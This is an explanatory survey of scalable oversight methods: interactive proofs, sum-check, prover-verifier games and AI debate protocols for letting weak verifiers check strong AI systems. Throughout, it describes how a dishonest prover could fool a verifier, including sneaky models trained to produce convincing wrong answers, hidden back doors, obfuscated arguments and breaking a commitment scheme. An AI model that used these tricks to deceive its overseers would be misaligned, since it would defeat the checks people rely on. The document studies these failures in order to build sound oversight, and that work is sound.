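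Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what a program does. If a property depends only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, if you had a perfect detector for programs that print a certain password, you could take any program, silence its output, and add a last line that prints the password. The new program would print the password exactly when the original halts, so the detector would solve the halting problem.

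Wentworth thinks checking is hard mainly because the checker has to work for every input, including those an adversary has chosen to fool it. He thinks everyday examples of checking look easy only because people don't need to catch everything. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, but if missing an error carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. He also thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

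### Sending work back

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that an overseer does not have to judge every possible case. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches. You can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Likewise, suppose you ask for a program that halts and get one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the basic axioms of arithmetic. You can reject it and ask for one that more clearly halts.

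Proof assistants apply this policy strictly. Lean's kernel rejects any proof with a missing step until the author supplies it, even if the theorem is true and the step is obvious to any mathematician. An overseer could treat programs similarly, for example by accepting only those that have no loops or recursion, or that come with a formal proof that they halt. The halting theorem rules out only a method that correctly decides whether every program halts, and an overseer who can refuse unclear work doesn't need one.

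But refusing unclear work helps only if the overseen system can produce a clear version with a feasible amount of work. For the Riemann hypothesis, it could produce one that was 17 million lines long. For a large piece of software that has to be secure against every attack, there may be no such version, and the overseer would reject everything. (Some claims without a short written proof can still be checked if the overseer can question the prover, as in interactive proofs.) The overseer must also be able to tell what is clearly correct, and an adversary would try to produce work that looks clearly correct but isn't.

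Christiano proposes countering the adversary by having someone else, possibly a second AI, look for the flaw and point it out, since it is then usually easy to confirm. He looked at some entries to a contest for malicious code that looks innocent, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once they knew where it was. He asked for examples of software flaws that are hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out.

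Wentworth replied that if such flaws exist, people would mostly fail to notice them. Even if somebody presented one, it would be hard to establish that it was a flaw. The lack of known examples is therefore very weak evidence that such flaws are rare. He also argued that juries are so unreliable that there must be cases where a lawyer explains exactly what is wrong with the other side's argument and an average person still can't verify it. Another participant answered that juries could be unreliable for other reasons.

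Christiano thought evidence could help answer the question. People can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and see how the difficulty grows. They can also look at fields where the truth eventually becomes known. For example, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody can follow her reasoning.

Wentworth's argument shows that checking work is not always easier than producing it, and that a lack of known flaws may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. Christiano's argument shows that oversight can often work even so, if the overseer is free to refuse work and somebody is willing to report flaws. Neither argument shows how often an important flaw would still be hard to confirm after someone reported it.

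The kernel bug of July 2026 fits both of their accounts. For years people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's checkers. Then improved AI models found several in a short time, which showed that the earlier record had been weaker evidence of reliability than it looked. But once Gopinathan had reduced the bug to a few lines, it was easy to confirm, because a system that proves "False" is certainly broken. A subtle mistake in Axiom's 5,600 lines of definitions might have no such test. Even if somebody pointed to the exact line, the overseer would still need to know a good deal of group theory to see that it was wrong.

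## Interactive proofs between a weak verifier and an unbounded prover

A written proof has to answer every objection in advance, which can make it too long to read. In 1985, computer scientists began to study what an overseer can check if it may also ask questions. They called the overseer the verifier, the system making the claim the prover, and their exchange an interactive proof. They found that a verifier with modest compute can check claims by a prover with unlimited computing power, including many claims for which nobody knows a short written proof. But this only works for claims about fully specified computations, and few claims about the safety of an AI system are of that kind.

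Suppose a friend says that two wines taste different, but they taste the same to you. You can test her claim by secretly tossing a coin to choose which wine to pour, then asking her which it is. If she can taste a difference, she will be right every time. If there is none, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So if she is right 20 times in a row, you can be almost certain that the wines differ, even though you still can't taste the difference.

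The same test can show that two networks have different shapes. Two networks have the same shape if you can relabel the points of one to get the other. That relabelling is a short certificate that the shapes match, but nobody knows how to always give a short certificate that they differ. The verifier can instead pick one network by coin toss, shuffle its labels, and ask the prover which one it was. If the shapes differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they match, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either network, so even an unbounded prover can only guess. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that a verifier who follows the rules learns nothing from this exchange except that the shapes differ.

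Both tests depend on the coin toss staying secret, because a friend who saw which bottle you picked up could answer without tasting anything. In other protocols, the verifier announces its random choices only after the prover has committed to an answer, and greater intelligence does not help the prover predict a fair coin beforehand.

### Completeness and soundness

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the standard definition of an interactive proof. The verifier is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and can make random choices, and the protocol must have two properties.

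- Completeness: for every true claim, there is a prover strategy that makes the verifier accept.
- Soundness: for every false claim, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the prover uses.

The wine test has a δ of 1/2 for a single glass, and repeating it makes δ as small as you like. Soundness does not assume that the prover is honest or that its abilities are limited, so the guarantee is just as strong however much more computing power the prover has than the verifier.

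Theorists call the class of questions with such protocols IP. Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the main technique for building these protocols, and Adi Shamir soon used it to prove that IP equals PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. In Hex, for instance, a prover can convince a verifier that the player to move can force a win, without writing out the full strategy.

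The theorem also covers claims that something does not exist, because swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to a PSPACE question gives another PSPACE question. A prover can therefore show a verifier that a network contains no group of k mutual friends, without a short certificate.

A polynomial-time verifier with a single prover cannot settle any question outside PSPACE through an interactive proof, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out the prover's best strategy by playing out one conversation at a time.

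### The sum-check protocol

The technique that Lund and the others found, the sum-check protocol, lets a verifier check the sum of a huge number of terms without adding them up. In a small example, the terms are the values of the polynomial g(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2 with x and y each set to 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The four values are 2, 2, 3 and 6, so the sum is 13.

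An honest prover claims 13, and the exchange goes as follows.

1. The prover adds up over y but leaves x open, which gives g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 5X + 4. It sends this line to the verifier.
2. The verifier checks that the line fits the claim. At 0 it gives 4 and at 1 it gives 9, and 4 + 9 = 13.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and works out that the line gives 54 there. The prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 54.
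4. The prover sends g(10, Y) = 30Y + 12. The verifier checks that 12 + 42 = 54.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The second line gives 222, which is 20 modulo 101. The verifier also works out g(10, 7) from the original formula, gets 20 as well, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 14. The true line, 5X + 4, would show that the claim is false, so the prover has to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 14, such as 6X + 4. The verifier rejects anything that is not a straight line, and two different lines meet at no more than one of the 101 possible values of X. These two meet at 0. If the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover can tell the truth from then on without being caught. If the verifier picks 10, the false line gives 64 where the true one gives 54, and the prover has to defend another false sum.

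The prover might then send 40Y + 12, since 12 + 52 = 64. This line agrees with the true one, 30Y + 12, only at Y = 0. If the verifier picks 7, the false line gives 90 and the formula gives 20, so the verifier rejects. The prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection in each of the two rounds, so its total chance of success is at most 2/101, or about 2%. Five runs with fresh random numbers would cut this to about three in a billion.

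With only four terms, it would have been easier for the verifier to add them up itself. But if g had 50 variables, the sum would have 2⁵⁰ terms, about a quadrillion. The verifier would only have to check 50 lines and evaluate g once, provided no variable appears in g to a higher power than the first. It would also use a much larger prime than 101, such as 2⁶¹ − 1, with which it would accept a false claim with a probability of at most about 1 in 46 quadrillion.

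You can turn a logical question into a sum by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. In a 3-SAT problem, you can convert each condition and multiply the results. The product is 1 for a choice of values that meets every condition and 0 for any other, so its sum over all choices is the number of solutions. "There is no solution" becomes "this sum is 0", which the sum-check protocol can test. The prime has to be larger than the number of possible choices, or a positive count could leave a remainder of 0 when divided by it. The polynomials now have a higher degree, so the prover sends curves instead of lines. Two different polynomials of degree d still agree at no more than d points.

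The verifier can catch a lying prover by asking about values like x = 10, which mean nothing in the original problem, where every variable is 0 or 1. If the verifier only sampled choices of 0s and 1s, the prover could hide a lie about one choice among a quadrillion. But that lie changes the result for most other values.

### What the prover has to compute

The general theorem puts no limit on the prover's work. This makes the soundness guarantee stronger, since it holds against every prover, but it makes completeness less useful. To prove that a 3-SAT problem with 200 variables has no solution, a prover that follows the protocol directly has to add up 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) terms. No AI system could do that, even if it were honest and its claim were true. A real overseer would not accept false claims, but would also have to reject many true ones because no prover could do the computation needed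 to prove them.

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum dealt with this problem in 2008 for a restricted class of computations. In their doubly-efficient proofs, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs even faster. The computation must be written as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates, whose wiring is regular enough for a very simple program to generate. The prover first states the output. The prover and verifier then use the sum-check protocol to turn a claim about one layer of gates into a claim about the layer before it, until they reach a claim about the input, which the verifier can check itself.

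In the theorem as Chen and colleagues state it, the prover's time is polynomial in S, the number of gates in the circuit. The verifier's time grows with n + D × polylog(S), where n is the length of the input, D is the number of layers and polylog(S) is a power of the logarithm of S. For example, a circuit might have a trillion gates in 1,000 layers and an input of a million bits. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40, so if the power is two and we ignore constant factors, the verifier needs about 2.6 million steps to check the trillion-gate computation.

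The verifier saves little if the circuit is nearly as deep as it is large, as when each step of a long calculation depends on the one before. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later result covers any polynomial-time computation that uses less memory than the length of its input, which includes some calculations of this kind.

Researchers have also reduced the prover's extra work. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) reports that earlier work had reduced the prover's time to the order of S log S for a circuit of size S. For circuits with sufficiently regular wiring, the prover in Thaler's version needs only a constant factor more time than running the circuit without a proof.

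### The claim has to be a computation

*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) applies these methods to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The parties fix the model and the request before the verifier's first random challenge, and the protocol then checks that the model's calculations follow the agreed steps. A customer could use this protocol to check that a company had not substituted a cheaper model, but it would not show whether the model's answer was true or dangerous to follow.

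For the claim "this system is safe", the verifier has nothing to evaluate in the last step of the sum-check protocol, because nobody has written a program that correctly computes whether an AI system's actions are harmful. An overseer could substitute a specifiable property, but the proof would then cover only that property. Mathematicians have the same difficulty when a formal statement in a proof assistant is weaker than the theorem they had in mind.

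Even a well-specified safety property can take too much computation to prove. One example is the claim that a certain model, run without randomness, never prints a certain password in reply to a prompt of up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). This claim lies in PSPACE, so an interactive proof of it exists. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, and a prover using the general protocol would have to sum over all of them. To avoid this, someone would have to find structure in the model that covers many prompts at once.

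Classical interactive proofs also model the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, but a person reviewing an AI's answer may make mistakes, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. This risk hardly matters for sum-check, because the person can leave the arithmetic to a small program she trusts, but it matters much more if the check requires her judgement.

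### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit and colleagues keep the classical verifier and train only the prover. Their "self-proving" model gives an answer and then has to prove it correct to a verifier, which a person has written by hand and proved sound. They tried this with a transformer that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The proof can be very short. If the model outputs 53 for 212 and 159, the verifier can confirm that 53 divides both. The model can then supply the equation 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

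The verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability on every input and for every model, but the model's ability to prove its right answers is guaranteed only on average, over the kind of inputs it trained on. If training goes badly, the user gets fewer answers, but the ones that pass are still reliable. This is a good trade for an overseer, but it is possible only where somebody can write a sound verifier.

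Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In the first, the model imitates transcripts of successful proofs. In the second, it interacts with the verifier and learns from the exchanges that the verifier accepts. The second method works only if the model can already produce some accepted proofs, so they suggest starting with the first.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced a different approach, in which the verifier is trained as well. Nobody has to write the verifier by hand, but there is no longer a proof that it is sound. In the best-known experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems. The prover had about 1,000 times as much pretraining compute as the verifier. It alternated between a helpful role, rewarded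 for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it. The researchers then retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the new solutions, so that old tricks would stop working, and repeated the cycle.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution reached 75 in tidy steps by multiplying by five both times.

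OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also tested whether solutions that a small model could check were easier for people to check. The researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each and, after excluding four who did no better than chance, collected 15,983 judgements. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer as on less optimized ones. After prover–verifier training, people could judge the solutions about as well as those of the starting model, but the model gained only half as much accuracy as it did from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60% after prover–verifier training and 80% after training for correctness alone.

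The experiment also varied the verifier's compute relative to the prover's. Training worked similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. With equal compute, the verifier did not become more robust from round to round, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, although they could not rule out badly chosen training settings. In this experiment, then, the verifier did not need to match the prover, and matching it may have been a disadvantage, but the method failed when the verifier was too weak.

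Robustness here is a much weaker property than soundness. The researchers tested it by training new sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. After the first round of training, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood 8,000 training steps of these attacks, but verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fifth round. A longer or cleverer attack might have fooled either. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it cannot directly train a verifier for questions that nobody can answer yet.

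The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems, then trained a second to rewrite its solutions in a form a small verifier could check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a model that received ordinary prover–verifier training. However, Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

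*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) trained the verifier and prover to converse, whereas neither of the two experiments above let the verifier ask questions. In a toy version of the network problem, with graphs of about ten points, the verifier was too limited to compare all the pairs alone, but with a prover's help it learned to recognize matching pairs almost perfectly. One simple strategy is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for a similar point in the other.

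In a harder test, GPT-4o helped the smaller GPT-4o-mini decide whether a program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The verifier that conversed with GPT-4o was about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. But some of this advantage probably came from the training method, because a modified method also made the lone verifier much more accurate.

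Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the best strategies in an idealized version of their game are valid interactive proofs. This idealized version penalizes the verifier for its worst-case performance, while training mostly improves its average performance. They therefore warn that the strong guarantees of complexity theory do not carry over to the trained systems, and they caution against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

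### Computations that consult a person

Chen and colleagues try to keep the guarantee while allowing for human judgement. They consider a computation that is fully specified except for an oracle it can question, such as a person or a database, whose inner workings nobody can see. In one of their examples, every passage of a long legal contract has to be right by a human expert's standards, but the expert has time to read only a few.

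The proof that IP equals PSPACE does not extend to such computations. At the end of the sum-check example, the verifier had to evaluate g at x = 10. A formula has a value there, but an expert can judge only real passages, not points between or beyond them. Protocols with two competing provers avoid this difficulty. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) show that no single-prover protocol can be efficient for every computation with an oracle. If the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

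Chen and colleagues therefore look at robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A vote among many judgements can be robust if the majority is clear. In one of their protocols, the prover runs the computation and commits to a list of all the questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed output with those answers. The verifier checks 2/ε randomly chosen entries by asking the oracle those questions itself.

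If ε is 1%, the expert has to answer 200 questions, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. If more than 1% of the answers on the list are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is about 13%. With 1,000 questions, it falls to about 1 in 23,000.

The robustness condition excludes many of the claims that matter most for safety. A program is free of back doors only if every part of it is, so one wrong answer about one line can change the result. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question, could make many tasks robust, but it would not help much here. If five people each judge 10,000 lines and the majority decides about each line, a prover can still hide a back door by falsifying three of the 50,000 answers. The verifier would have to check a large share of the answers to be likely to find one of the three.

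The protocol is also not sound against unlimited provers. A prover that could break the cryptography could change its list after seeing which entries the verifier wanted to check. It is awkward to assume that a highly capable AI couldn't do this, given the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 in some widely used cryptography. Chen and colleagues have other protocols for robust computations that are sound against any prover, but these take the verifier more time.

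Another protocol needs only one question to the oracle and does not require robustness. However, the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at points that don't correspond to any real input, as in the sum-check protocol. Any database can be converted into such a polynomial, but a person's judgement cannot be queried at such points.

In all of these protocols, the verifier is too weak to carry out the computation but still needs a description of it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the circuit has to be explicit and fixed at the start. An overseer could use such a protocol to check that an AI had followed a known procedure for reviewing a contract. But if the AI had worked out how to do something that no human knows how to do, the overseer would have no procedure to check it against. Chen and colleagues leave that case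 as an open problem, and they have not yet tested their protocols on real oversight tasks.

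## Debate between two strong systems before a weak judge

In an AI debate, two capable systems argue over a question and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who wins. Each debater is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge only has to settle the last small point they disagree on. Debate also suits computations that consult a person, where the strongest results about a single system proving its answer to a judge do not hold. Theorists have shown that the judge needs to read very little. It has been much harder to ensure that an honest debater with limited computing power can win, and no known protocol works if the judge gets the last small point wrong.

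### Following one line of argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game between two debaters. Each debater answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and at the end the judge picks a winner.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The full case for either place is a large tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge hears only one path through it. That path is informative because each debater had a strong incentive to choose the best reply available.

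The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test for each kind of question, but they also prove a theorem about an idealized version, in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and both debaters, Alice and Bob, play perfectly. If Alice makes one statement and Bob can't reply, her statement is a certificate, and the judge can settle questions in NP. Each further turn lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE. To settle whether the player to move in Hex can force a win, for instance, Alice and Bob can play the game out, and the judge only has to see who connected their two sides.

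The same method can check a count. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are four below 8 and two from 8 to 15, so at least one of hers must be wrong. She says four and three, and Bob points to the second half.
2. She splits that half into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to 12 to 15.
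3. She says there is one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. Bob points to 14 and 15.
4. She has to say which of the two is prime, and says 15. The judge works out that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

A debate over all the numbers up to 2²⁰⁰ would take only 200 rounds. The judge would check some additions and test one number for primality. Unlike the verifier in the sum-check protocol, the judge never has to evaluate a polynomial at a point that has no meaning in the original problem, so a person's judgement can serve as the final check.

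Bob's part is much harder because at every round he has to know which of Alice's two counts is false. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes up to 2²⁰⁰ takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. Their theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. They call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

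### Cross-examination

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe trials from 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles. A dishonest debater could say something ambiguous, wait to see where the argument went, and then claim to have meant whatever was convenient.

The researchers responded with cross-examination, which works much like interviewing suspects in separate rooms. Bob may question a copy of Alice as she was when she made a statement. The copy doesn't know what happened later in the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. Alice must therefore either settle every detail of her story in advance, which gives Bob a fixed account to attack, or risk contradicting herself. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers had to use a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate. With a language model, it is enough to rerun it without the later messages.

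In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in exponential time. The certificate can be exponentially long, too long to write out, but Alice only has to answer questions about individual lines of it, and her copies' answers have to agree.

Later papers also use the term for a simpler arrangement, in which Alice writes out a whole computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to work out how little a judge has to read.

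Suppose the debaters disagree about the output of a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million. Alice writes down the value of every gate. If her output is wrong, at least one gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob gives the number of such a gate, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads that number, the value Alice gave for the gate, and the values of its two inputs, which is at most 23 bits in total. If she wrote that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 outputs 1, she loses. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

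The judge can even hand over the work of judging. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out, step by step, the computation by which the judge would decide it, and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. With this trick, a judge who reads only O(log n) bits can decide every problem in PSPACE, where n is the length of the input. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows a fixed hint for each input length.)

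For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge reads around 20 bits, however complex the problem. That estimate is a little optimistic, because O(log n) allows for a constant factor. If the original judge's computation takes n² gates, the bound is 43 bits, which is about five typed characters. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and reading at random could reduce that by only about three.

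All these figures cover only what the judge reads and leave out the debaters' work. In the circuit example, Alice must write down a million values and Bob must check them, which is easy for a computer. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, the debaters may need exponential time to play well, and the theorem again assumes they have unlimited computing power. A judge who can decide the case from a few dozen bits is of little use if Bob cannot work out which of Alice's claims to challenge.

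### Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater in their physics debates could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to find. Such an obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither the judge nor an equally strong opponent can find with a feasible amount of effort.

The simplest illustration uses a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and argues that the 2,048-bit number has no prime factor below X and none between X and its square root. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which. If he challenges the true one, Alice defends it and wins. If he challenges the false one, she splits that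 range again. After 20 splits, the chance that he has guessed right every time is less than one in a million. If he could always choose correctly, he would reach a factor in about a thousand rounds, but no publicly known method can find one in a feasible time.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would succeed, since a judge could learn that dividing up the possible factors is a hopeless way to show that a number is prime. But they also give a recipe that works for any false claim. Suppose Alice wants to argue that an unsafe bridge is safe, and neither debater knows whether its steel meets a certain standard. She makes two claims:

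- The steel meets the standard.
- If the steel meets the standard, the bridge is safe.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. It is the first if the steel is substandard and the second if it isn't. (In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.) Alice can then split each claim in two using another statement that neither debater can settle. With the right wording, a true claim splits into two true ones, and the false claim splits into one true and one false. After two levels she has four claims, each equally likely to be the only false one. After 20 levels she has about a million, and still only one is false.

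Bob can honestly say that there must be a mistake somewhere, though he can't say where. But a dishonest Bob can say the same about a correct argument. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument laid out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to decide correctly at the end.

A reader suggested that Bob could start a new debate about whether Alice's argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply was that Bob might have no reason he could explain to the judge. For example, a physicist who has seen many similar problems may feel that an approach will get messy but be unable to turn that feeling into a step-by-step argument.

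Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could bring out anything a model knew, as long as a person could follow each step of some argument for it, even an exponentially long one. They concluded that this was too optimistic. If the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may make random choices and has a limited chance of error. In practice, the argument has to be short enough for a debater to write out in full. The one other option they saw was an argument so robust that it could fail only if it had many flaws, since a random search would then find one. Later researchers have developed protocols for both cases.

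### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with arguments that a debater can write out in full. Suppose Alice drafts a legal contract and explains why each passage is right. Bob reads everything and points to a bad passage if he finds one. A human expert then reads only that passage.

Alice can't hide a flaw from Bob here, because every step is on the page and simple enough to check. He may have to go through them all, but the work grows only in proportion to the length of the argument, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the full argument takes T steps and each question to a person is l bits long, then, with cross-examination,

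- an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps;
- the judge needs on the order of l log T steps;
- the judge puts a fixed number of questions to a person, however large T is.

If an argument has a billion steps and each question is 10,000 bits long, the honest debater needs about 30 billion steps and the judge about 300,000, ignoring constant factors. The method is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge are fast. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

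People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol treats their answers as random. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

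Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires that if every probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kε, for some constant K. The number of human answers needed then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. K can be as large as T, in which case the protocol doesn't reduce the human's work. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require millions of human answers about the one disputed step, which is far too many for practical use.

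Both versions assume that the debaters can predict accurately what a person would say about each step. Otherwise Bob would have to consult people about every step to find the bad one, and nobody would save any time.

The main restriction is that somebody has to write out the argument. For a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. This excludes a conclusion a model reached by experience or by a shortcut, if the argument in human terms would be too long to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that case open.

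### Estimating where the flaw might be

Code reviewers can often tell which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs without finding one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) bases a protocol on this. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, has to estimate how likely the smaller claims are to be true, but he doesn't have to find the flaw.

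After two levels, Alice's argument about the bridge consists of four claims, one of which is false. Bob says that exactly one is false but he doesn't know which, so each has a 75% chance of being true. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his probability for it is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she gets the direction right and loses the same amount if she gets it wrong.

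If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can only guess. Suppose she picks one of the four claims at random and says that 75% is too low. She gains 0.25 if the claim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. In the older form of debate, Bob lost if neither of them could find the flaw, but here Alice has nothing to gain from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

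Bob could also cheat by giving a low probability to a claim he knows to be true. The protocol compares his estimate for each claim with his later estimates for its parts, and Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts the direction of a mismatch. At the final level of this breakdown, human judgement replaces his estimates. The possible rewards grow from round to round, so an honest Alice who catches him late still ends with a net gain.

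This defence fails for some true arguments. Suppose Alice's claim depends on 100 steps, all correct. Bob says that each step is 99% likely to be right but that exactly one is wrong, so her conclusion is certainly false. His figure for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by pointing out the error. The protocol cannot distinguish this case from one in which Alice has hidden a single flaw.

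The theorem therefore requires an honest argument to be stable. Suppose each of the smaller answers is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors occur in whatever combination does the most damage. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that these errors change the conclusion is at most ρε, for every ε. The argument with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, because if each step is wrong 1% of the time and the errors never coincide, one step is always wrong and the argument always fails. If two thirds of the studies of a drug have positive results, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of about 4, since many studies would have to be wrong at once to change it.

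If Alice can answer all the smaller questions and has a stable argument, her average payoff over d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. If she sometimes lies, some Bob not much more powerful than she is can limit her payoff to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, so her best strategy is to answer correctly. This limit holds even if her argument is unstable. Unstable arguments fail whether they are true or false, so the overseer misses some true answers, but instability does not lead it to accept false ones.

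Most mathematical proofs are unstable, because one bad step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

The protocol has other limits. Bob's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. For two claims that factor is 64, and for ten it is about a billion. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's strategy has to suit Alice's, so Alice has to commit to hers first. Finally, the proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it builds him using the true answers, so developers can't follow its method and would have to hope that training finds him.

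The protocol dates from 2025. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the paper's current authors found the error and corrected the definition. They also noticed that the new definition matched fractional block sensitivity, a quantity theorists already used to study how many questions it takes to check an untrusted proof.

### Checking one claim at random

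Li and colleagues used that connection in 2026 to design a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Suppose 99 papers address a question, and everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them are sound and support the claim.

Bob can check one of the 66 papers at random instead of all of them. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so Alice must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. The chance that Bob picks one of those is at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4, even if he has no idea which they are.

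Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single lie could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 41 | 46% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |

The protocol sets a limit on how sensitive an argument may be. If Alice offers an argument that exceeds the limit, Bob points this out and she loses immediately. He can detect the violation from the argument's structure and the answers Alice has given, without knowing whether any of those answers is true.

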